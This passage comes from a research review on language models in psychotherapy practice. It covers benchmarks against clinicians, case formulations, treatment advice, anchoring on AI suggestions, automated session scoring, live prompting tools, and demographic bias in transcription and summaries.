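Newer models come close to clinicians on a narrower task. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) had ten models and 108 mostly early-career clinicians assess 100 possible signs and symptoms in three interviews with a simulated patient. The clinicians watched videos, while the models had only transcripts. Both groups marked each item "present", "absent" or "not assessable", and three expert trainers set the reference answers.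 GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on 72% of items, and the average clinician on 68%.

This is weaker evidence for GPT-5.1 than it seems. The researchers chose that model because it did best on these same three interviews. Its lead over the clinicians was not statistically significant on any of the interviews after correction for multiple tests. The clinicians' most common answer to each item was also more accurate than the model's.

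| Type of error, out of 300 answers | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "present" or "absent" when the experts said "not assessable" | 33 | 44 |
| Answered "not assessable" when the experts could judge | 37 | 5 |
| Confused "present" and "absent" | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 69 |

Overall, clinicians tended to infer too much and the model was more cautious, as Lenz and colleagues emphasize. But the model still gave a definite answer to 33 items that the experts thought couldn't be answered from the interview. Writing "No history of mania" in Nadia's file would be the same kind of mistake.

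Models may also overdiagnose. PsyPost's *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* describes vignette research at the University of California, San Francisco, in which models did so when they were not given expert-written decision trees.

### Drafting a formulation

The published comparisons of formulations used older models. For *A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations*, Abbas, Fosker and colleagues (2026) asked 20 junior doctors in Leicester, England, to write formulations for invented psychiatric cases and had GPT-3.5 Turbo do the same. The doctors took an average of 52 minutes and the model under 10 seconds. One psychiatrist scored all the formulations on a 36-point scale. The doctors scored 8.3 points higher, mainly because they covered more of the relevant information. The doctors and the model did not differ significantly in how well they connected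 it. Two of the doctors' formulations contained inaccurate details that weren't in the case history, while none of the model's did.

The model's printed example, about a man with bipolar disorder, recommends controlling his manic episode, addressing his drug use, finding him more support, and helping him understand his illness and keep taking his medication. These recommendations are reasonable, but they would suit many people with bipolar disorder, and a therapist still has to decide what to do with this man in the next session.

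Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness when five novice counselors used GPT-4o to help with case formulations in July 2024. The cases came from real counseling transcripts, some of them the novices' own. Supervisors who didn't know which formulations involved AI rated the AI-assisted ones higher for comprehensiveness and coherence. Ratings for complexity and specificity, which includes how closely a formulation fits the individual client, did not rise significantly. Five people are too few to rule out an improvement on those two measures, and counselors might do better on a second attempt at the same case even without a model.

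### Mapping a client's problems from transcripts

A model can also build a formulation from what the client said in sessions instead of the therapist's summary. Ong, Arnaout and colleagues tried this in *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (December 2025), a proof of concept using transcripts of 77 one-hour sessions with six clients, five with generalized anxiety disorder and one with depression.

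Llama 3.1 70B, running on local machines, first picked out remarks that mattered for treatment and grouped them into themes. For example, burying oneself in work and scrolling through social media might both come under "distraction from distressing emotions". Three models then voted on whether each theme strengthened or weakened the others, which produced a map of themes joined by arrows. One client's map showed that playing games on her phone relieved her exhaustion for a while but then made her feel guilty, a specific pattern that a therapist can work on.

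The model found more than 90% of the remarks that at least one of two human raters had marked as relevant. The two raters often disagreed about which remarks were relevant (agreement of 0.58). Raters gave the themes average scores of 2.15 to 2.25 out of 3 for relevance, novelty and usefulness. Agreement on the themes' various qualities ranged from 0 to 0.56.

To test the arrows in the AI maps, the researchers showed raters three maps of the same session, each made in a different way, and asked which was best. The raters agreed fairly well on which map was clearest (0.61), less well on which had the most meaningful connections (0.40), and hardly at all on which gave the most insight into the client (0.10). These figures measure agreement among raters, not how closely a map matched the formulation of the therapist who knew the client. The researchers found two clients' maps largely consistent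 with the original case descriptions, but they were comparing the maps with their own earlier study.

Ong and colleagues argue that therapists often see the same client differently, and that a map could help even if therapists interpret it in different ways. They may be right, but they haven't yet tested whether clients do better when therapists use the maps. The maps were also confusing because they had too many arrows, though each was plausible by itself. A therapist looking for what keeps a client stuck needs to know which few links matter most.

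### Recommending treatment

*Curbside Chatbots* is the broadest test of treatment advice. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models, using 19 cases that were each written in three versions, as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. They did not define correct answers, because experts disagree about when many treatments are appropriate.

The models largely agreed on psychotherapy. For borderline personality disorder, 98.5% of answers recommended dialectical behavior therapy, and for generalized anxiety, 92.5% recommended cognitive behavioral therapy. Both are standard treatments. But agreement among models is by itself weak evidence that a recommendation is right, since they were trained on much of the same text.

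The wording of a clinician's question can change a model's advice. When the researchers asked an open question, 8 of the 239 common suggestions (3%) were treatments that the models, asked separately, rated as poor first choices. The share rose to 136 of 777 (18%) when the question asked about a particular type of treatment, such as medication or procedures. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery to implant electrodes, appeared in 13% of answers to the open question and 95% of answers to the question about procedures. Two of the three versions of the procedure question gave brain stimulation as an example, which probably raised the 95% figure. Nearly all the answers that mentioned the surgery reserved it for illness that hadn't responded to other treatment, so a clinician who copied only the treatment's name would lose that key restriction.

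Models also gave clinicians more information. In response to the open question, they recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder, in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. But the clinician's version of each case named the diagnosis, while the patient's used everyday language, so the wording may partly explain the gap. A clinician who names the wrong disorder could therefore get confident, detailed advice for treating it.

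In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) studied one part of a treatment plan, the exposure hierarchy. People with this disorder are distressed by flaws in their appearance that others barely notice or can't see. In exposure therapy, they work through a hierarchy, which is a list of feared situations ordered from easier to harder, without checking mirrors or hiding the supposed flaw. GPT-5 wrote hierarchies for 72 invented clients, and specialists wrote them for 18 of the same clients.

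Three experts who didn't know who had written each list gave GPT-5's lists average scores of 4.39 to 4.90 out of 5 on five measures. The specialists' lists scored significantly higher on only one measure, the range of difficulty. In the team's earlier study of GPT-4 and obsessive-compulsive disorder, experts had found the specialists' lists more appropriate, specific and useful, and could usually tell which lists the AI had written. In the GPT-5 study, the experts identified the AI's list in only 17 of 54 attempts.

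GPT-5 has probably improved on GPT-4 here, but a difference would be hard to see in the scores because at least 95% of ratings on every measure were 4 or 5. The experts also believed they were rating trainees' work, which may have made them generous.

Lists got lower safety ratings when the client was completely convinced that their flaw was real, even if specialists had written them. In 30 of their 43 comments, the experts said that a list was too hard or too easy for the client, and these comments were disproportionately about GPT-5's lists. Pacing matters because exposure is distressing and people with this disorder have a higher risk of suicidal thoughts. A therapist can use the model's draft for ideas but should settle the order and pace with the client.

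### Why vignette results may not carry over

Specialists wrote the vignettes in that study, and GPT-5 was given what the client believed, what she did to feel safe and how much insight she had. A therapist with a new client has to find this out, sometimes from a person who is too ashamed to mention it, and work out which parts of a long conversation matter. Someone who has written a clear vignette has already done much of the diagnostic work. *The Digital Mirror* cites a comparison in which ChatGPT-4 was good at structuring psychiatric cases and suggesting possible diagnoses but did worse than physicians at in-depth interviewing and assessing risk. Even the real cases in *PsychBench* included histories and examination findings that clinicians had gathered.

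Flathers and colleagues cite research in which a writer's tone and demographic details changed the treatment models recommended. A model may therefore give a different answer to a therapist's hurried summary than to a researcher's polished one.

Scoring a plan is also hard when several would be reasonable. One therapist might start Nadia on cognitive behavioral therapy, another might work on her relationships, and a third might first help her get off night shifts. Researchers who compare a model's plan with one expert's will mark some good plans as wrong. They could instead ask experts whether a plan is acceptable, but the exposure ratings suggest that experts may approve nearly everything. Researchers would have to follow real clients to find out which plans help.

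### Anchoring on the model's suggestion

A first suggestion can narrow a clinician's thinking even when she intends to judge for herself. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first value or idea they meet and adjust too little. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* notes that a preliminary test result or another clinician's first impression can anchor a diagnosis. After reading that Nadia's childhood explains her depression, her therapist may ask a lot about the brothers and never bring up the shifts.

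For numerical judgments, researchers can measure the influence of advice by asking for an estimate before and after it:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a clinician estimates a client's risk of dropping out at 20%, sees a model's estimate of 60%, and settles on 40%, she has given the model's advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, the average weight was 0.51. The average of two estimates is often better than either, but moving halfway is a mistake when the advice deserved less weight. The measure also requires a first estimate, and a therapist who reads the model's formulation before forming her own has nothing to compare it with.

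Few experiments have tested this kind of influence on mental health decisions, and the two clearest didn't use chatbots. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in vignettes. Recommendations from an older kind of AI did not significantly improve their choices, and wrong recommendations could make those choices worse.

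*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 pediatric clinicians on real case records, some with a tool that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees were correct 69% of the time when the suggestion was right and never when it was wrong, though the published percentages imply that the second figure comes from only four decisions. Fully trained clinicians were still correct 67% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study didn't record clinicians' diagnoses before they saw the suggestion, so it can't show whether errors came from anchoring on the suggestion, general trust in the tool or the difficulty of the cases.

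Evidence from other fields makes the result more believable. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from AI. Inexperienced readers were 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial closer to a therapist's situation, in which a language model's wrong advice influenced physicians' diagnoses.

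The benefits and risks of using a language model may therefore both be greatest for beginners. Wang and colleagues had 60 psychiatrists complete clinical tasks with and without a model, and concluded that it could be particularly helpful to junior psychiatrists. But junior therapists are less able to recognize a bad suggestion, and Cooper and Gavazzi argue that clinicians develop judgment by working through difficult formulations themselves.

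This is another reason for therapists to write something down before opening the model's version, as the novices in Dai and colleagues' study did. Nadia's therapist could write just "a dosing error at work, then night shifts and bad sleep," and would then be more likely to notice that the model's formulation leaves out the shifts.

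## Scoring sessions and prompting therapists while they work

A good treatment plan does little for a client if the therapist doesn't follow it during sessions. Language models can compare a recorded session with the method the therapist meant to use, and some tools suggest replies to the therapist during the session. There is reasonable evidence for scoring recorded sessions but little for live prompting, and almost none of the evidence on live prompting comes from licensed therapists treating real clients.

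### How raters score a session

Treatment fidelity means whether the therapist did what the method calls for, and how well. Human raters usually score it with a checklist while listening to a recording or reading a transcript. The Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, for cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) with people who have psychotic disorders, has ten groups of six items. Under homework, the rater checks whether the therapist reviewed last week's task, explained the reason for the new one and asked whether the client expected trouble doing it.

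Each item gets one of three codes: appropriately included, appropriately omitted or inappropriately omitted. If a client arrives in tears because his brother has died, a therapist who skips the homework review still gets credit, so the rater has to understand the session as well as count what happened in it.

Rating a session often takes an expert longer than the session lasted, according to research cited in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*. Even well-organized trials rate only some sessions. In the trial behind *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* (Maaß, Witthöft and colleagues, 2025), independent raters judged the competence of 67 therapists at every fourth session. Ordinary clinics rarely rate sessions systematically. A supervisor who hears no recordings depends on the therapist's own account, which can't include omissions the therapist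 didn't notice, such as a question she failed to ask.

### Scoring with quoted evidence

The October 2026 study *Scaling Therapy Supervision* tested whether models small enough to run on local computers could rate sessions. The researchers had transcripts of 318 one-hour CBT sessions with 45 people who had schizophrenia or another illness with psychosis. Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the sessions between them, including ten that both rated.

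In the researchers' preferred setup, the model gets the whole transcript and one group of six items. For each item, it copies out the relevant passages, compares them with the criterion, and then gives a pass or a fail. Ten runs cover the 60 items. An item also passes if the therapist was right to omit it.

The researchers measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

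Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.46 this way, but only 0.31 when it gave its verdict before its evidence and 0.26 when it had to handle all 60 items at once. The two supervisors' kappa with each other was 0.71. If two raters each pass 80% of items, they would agree on 68% by chance, so a kappa of 0.46 means that they agree on about 83%, and 0.71 means about 91%. Over 60 items, that is roughly ten disagreements between the model and an expert, compared with five or six between two experts.

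The 0.46 figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried 45 combinations of model and method on the same 30 sessions. A larger Google model, Gemma4-26B, reached 0.50 in a different setup, but it passed therapists on too many items. When Qwen rated all 318 sessions three times, about 10% of its labels changed between runs, or around six items per session.

Accuracy depended heavily on the skill. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates on items the experts passed and items they failed. Guessing would score 0.50.

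| Group of items | One of its six items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Social skills training | Engages the client in a role play | 0.87 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | Seems open, not defensive | 0.78 |
| Choice of intervention | Picks techniques relevant to a key problem | 0.71 |
| Homework | Reviews the previous week's task | 0.71 |
| Agenda | Sets priorities for the session | 0.68 |
| Key cognitions | Links a thought to a feeling | 0.67 |
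| Understanding | Reflects back feelings as well as ideas | 0.63 |
| Guided discovery | Uses questions to explore other explanations | 0.55 |
| Feedback | Asks for reactions to the session | 0.54 |
| Collaboration | Offers the client choices | 0.53 |

The figure for interpersonal effectiveness is very uncertain, because therapists seldom failed those items. The model was close to guessing when it scored whether therapists asked clients for feedback, which is one of the easiest behaviors to spot, so its poor results were not limited to subtle skills.

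The model had to answer a few items that were impossible to judge properly from the text. One was whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, but the model had no audio. Another was whether she spoke without frequent hesitations, but the researchers' software had already deleted every "um" and "uh".

Two further checks indicate that the model can tell which treatment a client is getting. In a separate trial, one therapist gave some clients CBT and others only supportive conversation. The model scored the CBT sessions higher on all five CBT skills, and the difference was significant for four of them. In the main study, its scores for social skills training rose from 1.30 to about 3.22 out of 6 in weeks 7 and 8, when the manual calls for that training. Telling good CBT from mediocre CBT is harder, and no expert had rated the sessions in the separate trial.

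### Turning scores into supervision

The software then wrote feedback for the therapist on the three CBT skills with the lowest scores, with one sentence of praise and one specific suggestion for each. Three mental health experts rated 30 of these texts. Their average ratings were 4.62 out of 5 for concrete suggestions, 4.31 to 4.40 for clarity, and 4.20 to 4.40 for whether they would feel comfortable giving the text to someone they supervised. Adding passages from the treatment manual made little difference. When the experts compared pairs of texts, they barely agreed on which was better.

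None of the three questions covered whether the feedback was true of the session. As with the marks out of 5 in *TN-Eval*, a high score shows that the advice sounded useful but not that it was accurate. The suggestions also concern what the model identified as missing, which is harder to check than what the therapist did. A supervisor can check a claim that a therapist used role play badly by reading the quoted passage, but has to search the whole session to check a claim that she never asked about homework.

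*Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* warns that a system processing each turn separately can give repetitive or contradictory advice that ignores where the session is going. After one reply it may tell a therapist to explore more, and after the next it may tell her she asked too many questions.

Few studies test whether automated feedback improves therapy. *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) reports a small proof-of-concept experiment in which AI feedback helped counselors respond better to resistant clients. Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026), in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*, evaluated fidelity scoring for training on simulated sessions. The Eleos trial tested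 automated feedback only as part of a larger package.

The University of Pennsylvania, the US National Institute of Mental Health and the company Lyssn planned a more direct test, comparing AI fidelity feedback with ordinary supervision for 50 therapists in four community clinics, according to the trial description on TrialX. DecenTrialz's *AI-Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT* lists the trial as completed, but the results do not appear to be public yet. They should be better evidence of the value of automated supervision than another measure of agreement would be.

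### What an ICC of 0.60 to 0.81 allows

Models can also rate qualities that matter in most kinds of therapy. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of about 2,000 hours of therapy with 37 clients. Models rated the empathy in each thing the therapist said, how personal the client's replies were, what emotions those replies expressed, and the rapport between the two people.

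On samples of these transcripts, the researchers compared the models' ratings with those of trained students. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

ICC = variance between sessions ÷ (variance between sessions + variance from disagreement between raters)

An ICC of 1 means raters give identical scores. If a model scored every session two points higher than the humans did, an ordinary correlation would still be perfect, but this kind of ICC would fall below 1.

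The ICCs ran from 0.60 for a therapist's expressions of warmth and concern to 0.81 for rapport. These are ICC(2,k) values, which measure the reliability of several ratings averaged together and so are higher than the reliability of a single rating. Six students rated rapport with an ICC of 0.72, which implies only about 0.30 for one student. The model's 0.81 for rapport is probably higher because of averaging too, since its ordinary correlation with the human ratings was 0.68.

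Under the guidelines that Chen and colleagues cite, agreement of 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or more is excellent. But they note that, by convention, measures used for clinical decisions should exceed 0.75, and several of theirs don't. Most of their raters were psychology students, so the figures don't show whether the measures agree with experienced therapists' ratings.

The typical error in one score follows from the ICC:

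Typical error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − ICC)

If therapists' empathy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a typical error is 6.3 points with an ICC of 0.60 and 4.4 points with an ICC of 0.81. A clinic that ranked two therapists on a five-point difference in a single session could easily get their order wrong. Random errors matter less across 119,233 client remarks because they largely cancel out. This let Chen and colleagues detect that clients disclosed slightly more after an empathic remark, although the effect was under a tenth of a standard deviation. Rating more sessions doesn't cancel out an error that a model makes consistently, such as misreading a particular way of speaking.

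### What a therapist sees during a session

Tools for live prompting differ in how much they write. *Psy-Copilot* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that shows the therapist possible replies, similar past conversations and related strategies. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for email counseling that shows panels beside the client's message. These include a summary, a map of the people in the client's life, hypotheses about their relationships and ideas for the next step.

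A counselor answering email has time to read the software's suggestions. In a spoken session, the software has to transcribe the client's words, identify who spoke and generate a suggestion, which the therapist then has to read while listening. Reading 40 words takes about ten seconds at a normal speed, and by then the client may have changed the subject or noticed the therapist looking at a screen.

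Live suggestions take some of a therapist's attention even when the therapist doesn't use them. In *The Development of an AI-Assistant to Therapists in a Chat-based Psychological Intervention*, Deshpande, Fishere and colleagues had six therapists try live suggestions in simulated 20-minute chats. Two used them often. The other four kept checking the sidebar but didn't use the suggestions.

That assistant retrieved earlier therapists' messages instead of writing new ones because it was built for a program that treats people who view child sexual abuse material, a subject that content filters on commercial language models blocked. A therapist who relied on live prompts could lose them without warning when a client raised a subject the model's developer had blocked.

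The model also has less information about the client than the therapist does. Suppose a man goes quiet after mentioning his father. His therapist remembers from an earlier session that the father died a year ago this week, so she waits. A model with only today's conversation might suggest a breathing exercise. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), several novice counselors practicing with simulated patients rejected suggestions that didn't take into account what the patient had already told them.

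Giving the model more to read doesn't always help. When Steigerwald and colleagues supplied counseling literature to the program that mapped clients' relationships, its maps began to include people who weren't in the clients' lives, so the team removed the literature from that feature.

A suggestion can also fit the conversation without being what a good therapist would say. A researcher interviewed by the University of Toronto described this as the main finding of a study of motivational interviewing, a method for helping people resolve mixed feelings about change.

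### Tests of live suggestions

The largest body of evidence comes from a crisis hotline in India that counsels people over WhatsApp. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied a tool that drafts a complete reply when a counselor asks for one. The counselor can edit, send or discard the draft. The counselors were volunteers and employees, many with degrees in psychology.

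Of the 56 users who answered a survey, 98% found the tool helpful and 79% felt less stressed when they used it. Some said it caught things they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband from the conversation. However, the survey went only to people who had used the tool for at least a month, so it left out anyone who tried it and quickly gave up.

Counselors sent 94,209 messages while using the tool, and 27,778 of them differed substantially from the draft. The paper describes the remaining 70.5% as messages without substantial edits, though these seem to include some where the counselor rejected the draft. In the edited messages, counselors most often removed a question (55%). They removed expressions of empathy in 33% and added them in 7.5%, although empathetic phrasing was the benefit they volunteered most often in the survey. They may have valued a reminder to be kind but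 found the drafts too effusive.

Opinions differed most on emergencies. About 20% of survey respondents said the tool helped most in cases of suicide and self-harm, while 14% said it helped least in those cases. One newer counselor preferred to work without it because it was slow: "I can write a better response than waiting for the copilot." Others complained that it moved on to coping techniques before the client had finished explaining the problem. More than half of the 20 counselors interviewed worried about losing skills, and one feared being unprepared for telephone work, where there would be no draft to work from.

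Pham and colleagues cite earlier research at the same hotline that found the tool improved counseling on 23 measures of quality, but they did not measure whether clients felt better or stayed safer.

A randomized trial at a Dutch suicide helpline had less favorable results. In *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that showed counselors the five situations from earlier successful chats that were most similar to the current one. The tool did not significantly raise counselors' confidence in their own ability. However, counselors used it often in long conversations, which suggests they wanted help when a chat was difficult.

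In the email study, Steigerwald and colleagues had 34 professional counselors write to trained students playing clients. The counselors opened the panels with ideas for the next step (17% of panel openings) and hypotheses about the case (16%) somewhat more often than the summaries. Curiosity about a new tool may partly explain this preference.

| Study | Who saw the suggestions | Whom they were helping | Main result |
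|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Crisis counselors, including volunteers | Real people, by chat | Counselors liked it; client outcomes not measured |
| Salmi and colleagues | Suicide helpline counselors | Real people, by chat | No significant gain in confidence |
| Steigerwald and colleagues | 34 professional counselors | Students playing clients, by email | Ideas and hypotheses opened most |
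| Deshpande and colleagues | Six therapists | People playing clients, by chat | Two of six used suggestions often |

All four studies used typed messages, and none shows what happens when a licensed therapist gets suggestions from a language model while talking with a client in ongoing treatment. The often-cited 19.6% increase in empathy comes from a 2023 trial of HAILEY, an older tool that rewrote the replies of online peer supporters, who weren't therapists and weren't providing therapy. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, an August 2026 review, found only ten studies of models supporting treatment, five of them based on written vignettes, and doesn't list live prompting of therapists among the uses.

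Clients may not want it either. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports a 2026 survey in which 201 adults rated the acceptability of imaginary therapy from 1 to 7. Therapy without AI scored 6.57. Acceptability fell by 3.09 points when the therapist openly used AI to help with their side of a video session, and by 4.65 when they used it secretly, such as by consulting ChatGPT without telling the client. The respondents were members of the public reacting to a description, and some might feel differently about a therapist they already trusted.

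### Supervision or surveillance

Automated scoring seems most promising for therapists who otherwise get no feedback on their sessions. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that supervision greatly improved the relationship between therapist and client compared with no supervision, but had almost no benefit over other active forms of support. Each result rests on only four comparisons and concerns human supervisors, but together they suggest that getting some feedback may matter more than what kind it is.

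In a clinic where 20 therapists each see 20 clients a week, a supervisor would need 400 hours to hear every session. A model could pick out a few worth hearing. Even if it picked imperfectly, she might learn more from its choices than from sessions the therapists chose themselves.

One problem is that an employer can use the same scores to rank staff. That possibility was there by 2020, when Sadeh-Sharvit and Hollon proposed in *Leveraging the Power of Nondisruptive Technologies to Optimize Mental Health Treatment* that session data could inform supervisors, program directors and decisions about resources, as well as the therapist. Sadeh-Sharvit worked for Eleos Health, whose platform the paper presents.

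Its dashboard also shows how scoring can encourage therapists to do whatever is easy to count. A technique got a black check mark if the therapist had used it at least three times in a session, and a gray one for once or twice. In the paper's example, a therapist noticed from her report that she had asked few questions that would help the client test his assumptions, and she asked colleagues for advice. The count was useful there, but if her pay depended on black check marks, she would have a reason to ask a third such question even when the client needed her to stop talking.

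Measuring clients' emotions could do more harm, even where software that detects them is legal. Chen and colleagues found that clients expressed slightly more sadness and anxiety, and less enjoyment, after empathic remarks. This may well happen in good therapy, when a client is finally talking about a loss. A manager who took cheerful sessions as a sign of quality would give lower ratings to therapists who helped clients talk about their losses.

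The strongest argument for monitoring is that clients have an interest in it. Some therapists do poor work unobserved for years, and a rule that lets only the therapist see her scores would protect them too. But current scores can't support decisions about someone's job. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* warns against using its system to judge competence or employment without human review, and the system's disagreement with experts on perhaps ten items in 60 is enough to justify that warning. A therapist whose clients are in crisis may also have good reasons to cover less of the method.

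A clinic could let therapists see their own feedback first and have the supervisor listen to a session before raising any concern about it. It could also keep individual scores out of pay and performance reviews, and investigate serious concerns using the recording rather than the score. This takes more of the supervisor's time than ranking therapists by score, and it depends on the employer keeping to these limits once the scores exist.

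## Unequal errors across groups of clients

An AI scribe that gets 95% of statements right overall could be right 98% of the time for most clients and only 80% of the time for one client in six. A therapist who sees few clients from the smaller group might never notice the difference. Unequal errors can arise when software transcribes a session, when a model summarizes it, and when a therapist asks a model for a diagnosis or a plan. Much of the evidence comes from general medicine and social care.

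### Accents, dialects and difficult subjects

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded research interviews. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) reports that the average word error rate was 35% for the 73 Black speakers and 19% for the 42 White speakers. More than 20% of the Black speakers' clips produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the White speakers' clips. Errors rose with the number of features of African American English in a person's speech. The errors came from the part of the software that interprets sounds, not the part that predicts likely words. Newer systems make fewer errors overall, but that doesn't show that the gap between Black and White speakers has closed.

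In the closest test in mental health, *Using HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act)–Compliant Transcription Services*, Seyedi, Griner and colleagues (2023) ran Amazon Transcribe, Zoom's transcription and Whisper on 65 interviews modeled on a psychiatric intake. Error rates did not differ significantly between women and men, between White people and everyone else, or between people with and without a mental health condition. Whisper's median error rate was 16.1% both for people with a condition and for those without.

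The result for race is weaker than it sounds because only 26 participants were not White. The researchers had to combine 14 Black participants with Asian, Hispanic and mixed-race participants, which could hide a gap affecting one group. All the participants were native English speakers, with an average of 17 years of education. The evidence on age and speech disorders is mostly the earlier Whisper findings on hesitations and long pauses, none of which came from therapy.

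Transcription accuracy may depend as much on what a client talks about as on how she speaks. In *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, a 2020 test on therapy recordings, the word error rate was 25% overall but 34% for sentences that clinicians had identified as related to harm. Clients at risk may therefore get less accurate transcripts of the passages where accuracy matters most.

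Even a perfect transcript would preserve a client's dialect, which could affect the language model's output. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026), a study of emergency triage, cites research that found covert bias in language models against speakers of African American English.

### The same record with one detail changed

To look for bias in summaries, researchers usually give a model the same record twice with one detail changed, such as the client's gender. This is a counterfactual test. In simplified form, a model passes if this holds for every possible output:

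P(output | woman, same record) = P(output | man, same record)

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied the test to 617 social care records of older people in London. Summaries by Google's Gemma mentioned physical health about 5% more often and mental health 8% more often when the record described a man. They used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences.

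Gemma's bias came mostly from leaving details out of women's summaries and rarely from inventing diagnoses for men, which makes it hard to spot in review. Rickman argues that women could receive less care as a result. This is plausible, but the study didn't test whether care managers would decide differently. The studies of therapy notes described earlier didn't swap clients' identities, so they can't show whether progress notes have the same problem.

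Bias can also appear as false details. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write reports on 200 medical patients while varying the patients' race. They found bias in how it restated patient information in 16 reports, including an invented safari trip to South Africa for Black men.

A model's wording may differ between groups of patients even when the facts are the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model can keep the same answer but add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or reliability to its explanation. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) used 98 sentence templates from real clinical notes to test an older model that predicts missing words. Changing a patient's race and gender altered how likely the model was to choose words that judged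 behavior. About two-thirds of the significant associations contradicted the pattern in the hospital notes used to train the model, so removing biased notes might not have fixed them.

The counterfactual test is limited because a model may answer differently when given the same case twice, so researchers need to repeat each version to see how much the answers vary by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical AI agent changed its decision in 8.7% of such repeats, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned caution with controlled drugs. A difference between groups smaller than this chance variation could be noise.

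How researchers signal identity also matters. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) notes that developers increasingly try to reduce bias linked to explicitly stated attributes. A test that uses the words "a Black client" might therefore miss bias that a name would reveal. Identity can't be swapped in some records. Rickman, for example, excluded records that mentioned domestic violence because changing the pronouns would have changed the situation.

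The most serious limit for therapy may be that a swap keeps the client's words the same. Real clients from different backgrounds may describe the same distress differently, and the test would not detect whether a model interprets some of their descriptions more accurately than others.

Biased wording can also come from the clinician. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which more stigmatizing language in a case led to less aggressive treatment advice. A therapist who pastes in an old note that calls a client "manipulative" might get a worse plan for that client.

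### Diagnosis and treatment advice

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, reports that 15 of 16 studies found gender bias, but that results for race were mixed. Studies that find bias may be easier to publish, so the 15 of 16 figure could overstate how common gender bias is.

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, 2025) tested four models on ten cases covering five diagnoses. Each case had one version that didn't mention race, one with a name common among Black Americans, and one that also stated that the patient was Black. Psychologists scored the 120 answers for bias from 0 to 3. Diagnoses changed little, but treatment advice often got worse when the case implied or stated the patient's race. TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations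 by LLMs* reports that most models scored 2.0 or more for treatment of schizophrenia and anxiety. ChatGPT and a medical model, NewMes-15, left out medication for ADHD when the case stated that the patient was Black, and Claude suggested guardianship for depression.

A proposal to take away someone's legal independence is alarming, but the study can't show that race caused it. Gershengoren (2025) points out in *Generative AI* that the researchers collected only one response for each version of a case. Claude might have suggested guardianship on a second try at the neutral version. The study also compared Black patients with patients of unstated race, so it doesn't show what the models would have advised for patients described as White.

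In a later, larger audit, Pendse and colleagues (2025) changed names, pronouns and descriptions in 97 psychiatric training cases to represent 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly by race, but it was lower for nonbinary patients. The model diagnosed antisocial behavior and cultural bereavement only in patients of color, and used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men.

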